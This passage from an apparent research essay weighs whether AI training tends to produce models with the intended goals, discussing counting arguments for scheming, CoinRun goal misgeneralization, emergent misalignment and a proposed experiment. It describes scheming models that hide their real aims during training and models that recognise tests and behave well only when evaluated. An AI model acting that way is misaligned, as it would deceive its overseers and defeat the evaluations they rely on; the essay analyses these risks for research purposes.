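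### Which rule training favours

When tests cannot tell the rules apart, the odds that a model has learned a particular rule depend on which rules training tends to produce. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope criticize one common way of estimating those odds. They quote the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that a very wide range of goals would lead a scheming model, which hides its real aims, to do well in training, while an honest model needs fairly specific goals. On this view, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more ways to be one.

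Belrose and Pope reply that counting possible rules is a poor way to predict which rule a network will learn, because the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks fail on new data. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems, although the number of functions that fit those examples has about 430 million digits and almost all of them give wrong answers on the remaining problems. Training can also reach bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to such networks and still ended at a network that scored 98.5 per cent.

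They also doubt that a learned system has one underlying goal. In their view, it has many habits that particular situations trigger, and "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. The CoinRun agent fits this description fairly well, since its actor did not head for the places to which its critic gave the highest value.

This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it does not remove the problem. In the addition example, the new problems came from the same source as the training problems, and CoinRun agents also do well on new levels like those they trained on. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that training scores predict scores on fairly different data too, but the X-ray and camera-trap results show large drops. They also argue that deep learning must favour what people want, because otherwise it would not be economically useful. But companies sell the systems that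 generalized well and drop the others, so the systems on sale are a selected sample.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to an earlier essay by Pope and Belrose, accepts that an AI will easily predict what people want. The worry is that the AI will care about things that match people's wishes only within the narrow range of situations and abilities covered in training. Evidence that a model understands instructions in unfamiliar situations would not settle this dispute about motives, because it only shows what the model knows.

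The 2 per cent result in CoinRun is the strongest sign that training can favour the right goal once the data contain a little evidence for it. Many other rules would also have fitted the mixed levels, such as "seek the coin only if it is in one of the places seen so far", but the agents learned something much closer to the intended rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a method meant to find such evidence automatically. It concentrates training on the levels with the largest regret, much as group DRO concentrates on the worst group. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent got in a level and the best it could have got. In grid worlds, this made agents more robust than ordinary training on random levels. The method can use only levels that the designers' generator can produce.

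### Differences between a detector and an assistant

People often describe perception errors as incoherent and contrast them with the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives the distinction a measure:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency towards one particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. By this measure, many of the perception failures in the experiments are not incoherent, because they come from bias. For example, a classifier that calls every animal on sand a camel has a strong bias. But each wrong label is a separate mistake, and the classifier does nothing to bring about the next one. An agent's errors can add up, and they add up faster when they are consistent, just as a walker gets 100 steps from the start by taking 100 steps in one direction but only about 10 steps away if the directions are random.

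*The Hot Mess of AI* argues that more capable systems may fail mainly through variance, and reports that in an artificial setting variance came to dominate as models grew. If that holds for agents in general, their failures would look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. Brown and Young measured coherent preferences, which point the other way, but their agents were small networks in mazes, so neither result can be applied to advanced systems with much confidence.

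Language models also learn from vastly more varied data than a bird classifier or a game agent. Their training text contains many descriptions of what people want and why, so the intended rule is available to them, and a few examples may be enough to select it. This breadth probably helps, but it has not been enough to prevent surprises. Gopher could do the arithmetic and still generated a request for the value of 6. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which four models, each with a different kind of initial training data, all became misaligned after narrow training, including the one that had been least misaligned before it.

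A general-purpose assistant also has no declared envelope, so the claim about satisfied envelopes does not strictly apply to it. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, consider it practically impossible to write anything like an operational design domain for such a model, since nobody can systematically describe its possible inputs. Developers therefore compare models on benchmarks, which leaves them in a weaker position than a driverless car company that can at least exclude snow from its envelope. Mock and colleagues recommend testing each application built on the model, and a company could declare an envelope for a narrower application, such as an assistant that only handles insurance claims.

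The last difference has no real counterpart in perception. A pedestrian detector may behave differently on a test track, but only because the pictures differ. Barzdukas and colleagues write that there is already extensive evidence that leading language models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. For such a model, being tested is a condition like rain or darkness, but one that is present in every ordinary test. Adding tests of other conditions therefore doesn't show whether the model behaves differently in real use. Testers can make the difference harder to detect by replaying records of real use, but they cannot easily replay the rare, high-stakes situations that matter most. Models that behave well only when tested would also look safe in the accident statistics until such a situation came up.

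### How much the analogy can support

Failures of perception give good reason to accept that good results under tested conditions do not determine the rule a model has learned, but CoinRun and the experiments on language models already demonstrate this for behaviour. Perception failures give almost no evidence about whether an advanced system will pursue a wrong goal coherently, or how harmful that goal would be, and the danger depends on both. The two sides disagree mostly about what training favours, which cannot be inferred from the error rate of a bird classifier.

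Researchers could test this more directly by training language-model agents on realistic tasks with two goals that nearly always coincide, such as solving a customer's problem and getting the customer to close the request. They would add a small share of tasks that separate the two goals, and measure how large that share has to be before the agents pursue the intended goal in new kinds of task. Repeating this for models of different sizes would show whether the required share shrinks as models grow. The researchers should publish their predictions first, to test whether training history predicts behaviour. Brown and Young have made such predictions for mazes, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a language model's internal activity before narrow training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

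If a share well below 2 per cent were enough for the largest models, and they needed less than small ones, the result would strongly support the view of Belrose and Pope and greatly weaken the analogy with classifiers. If the largest models needed as much as small ones or more, and pursued the wrong goal more skilfully, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann would have the better case. The experiment could still mislead if a model recognized it as a test. Researchers could partly check for this by varying how artificial the tasks look and seeing whether the agents' choices change.
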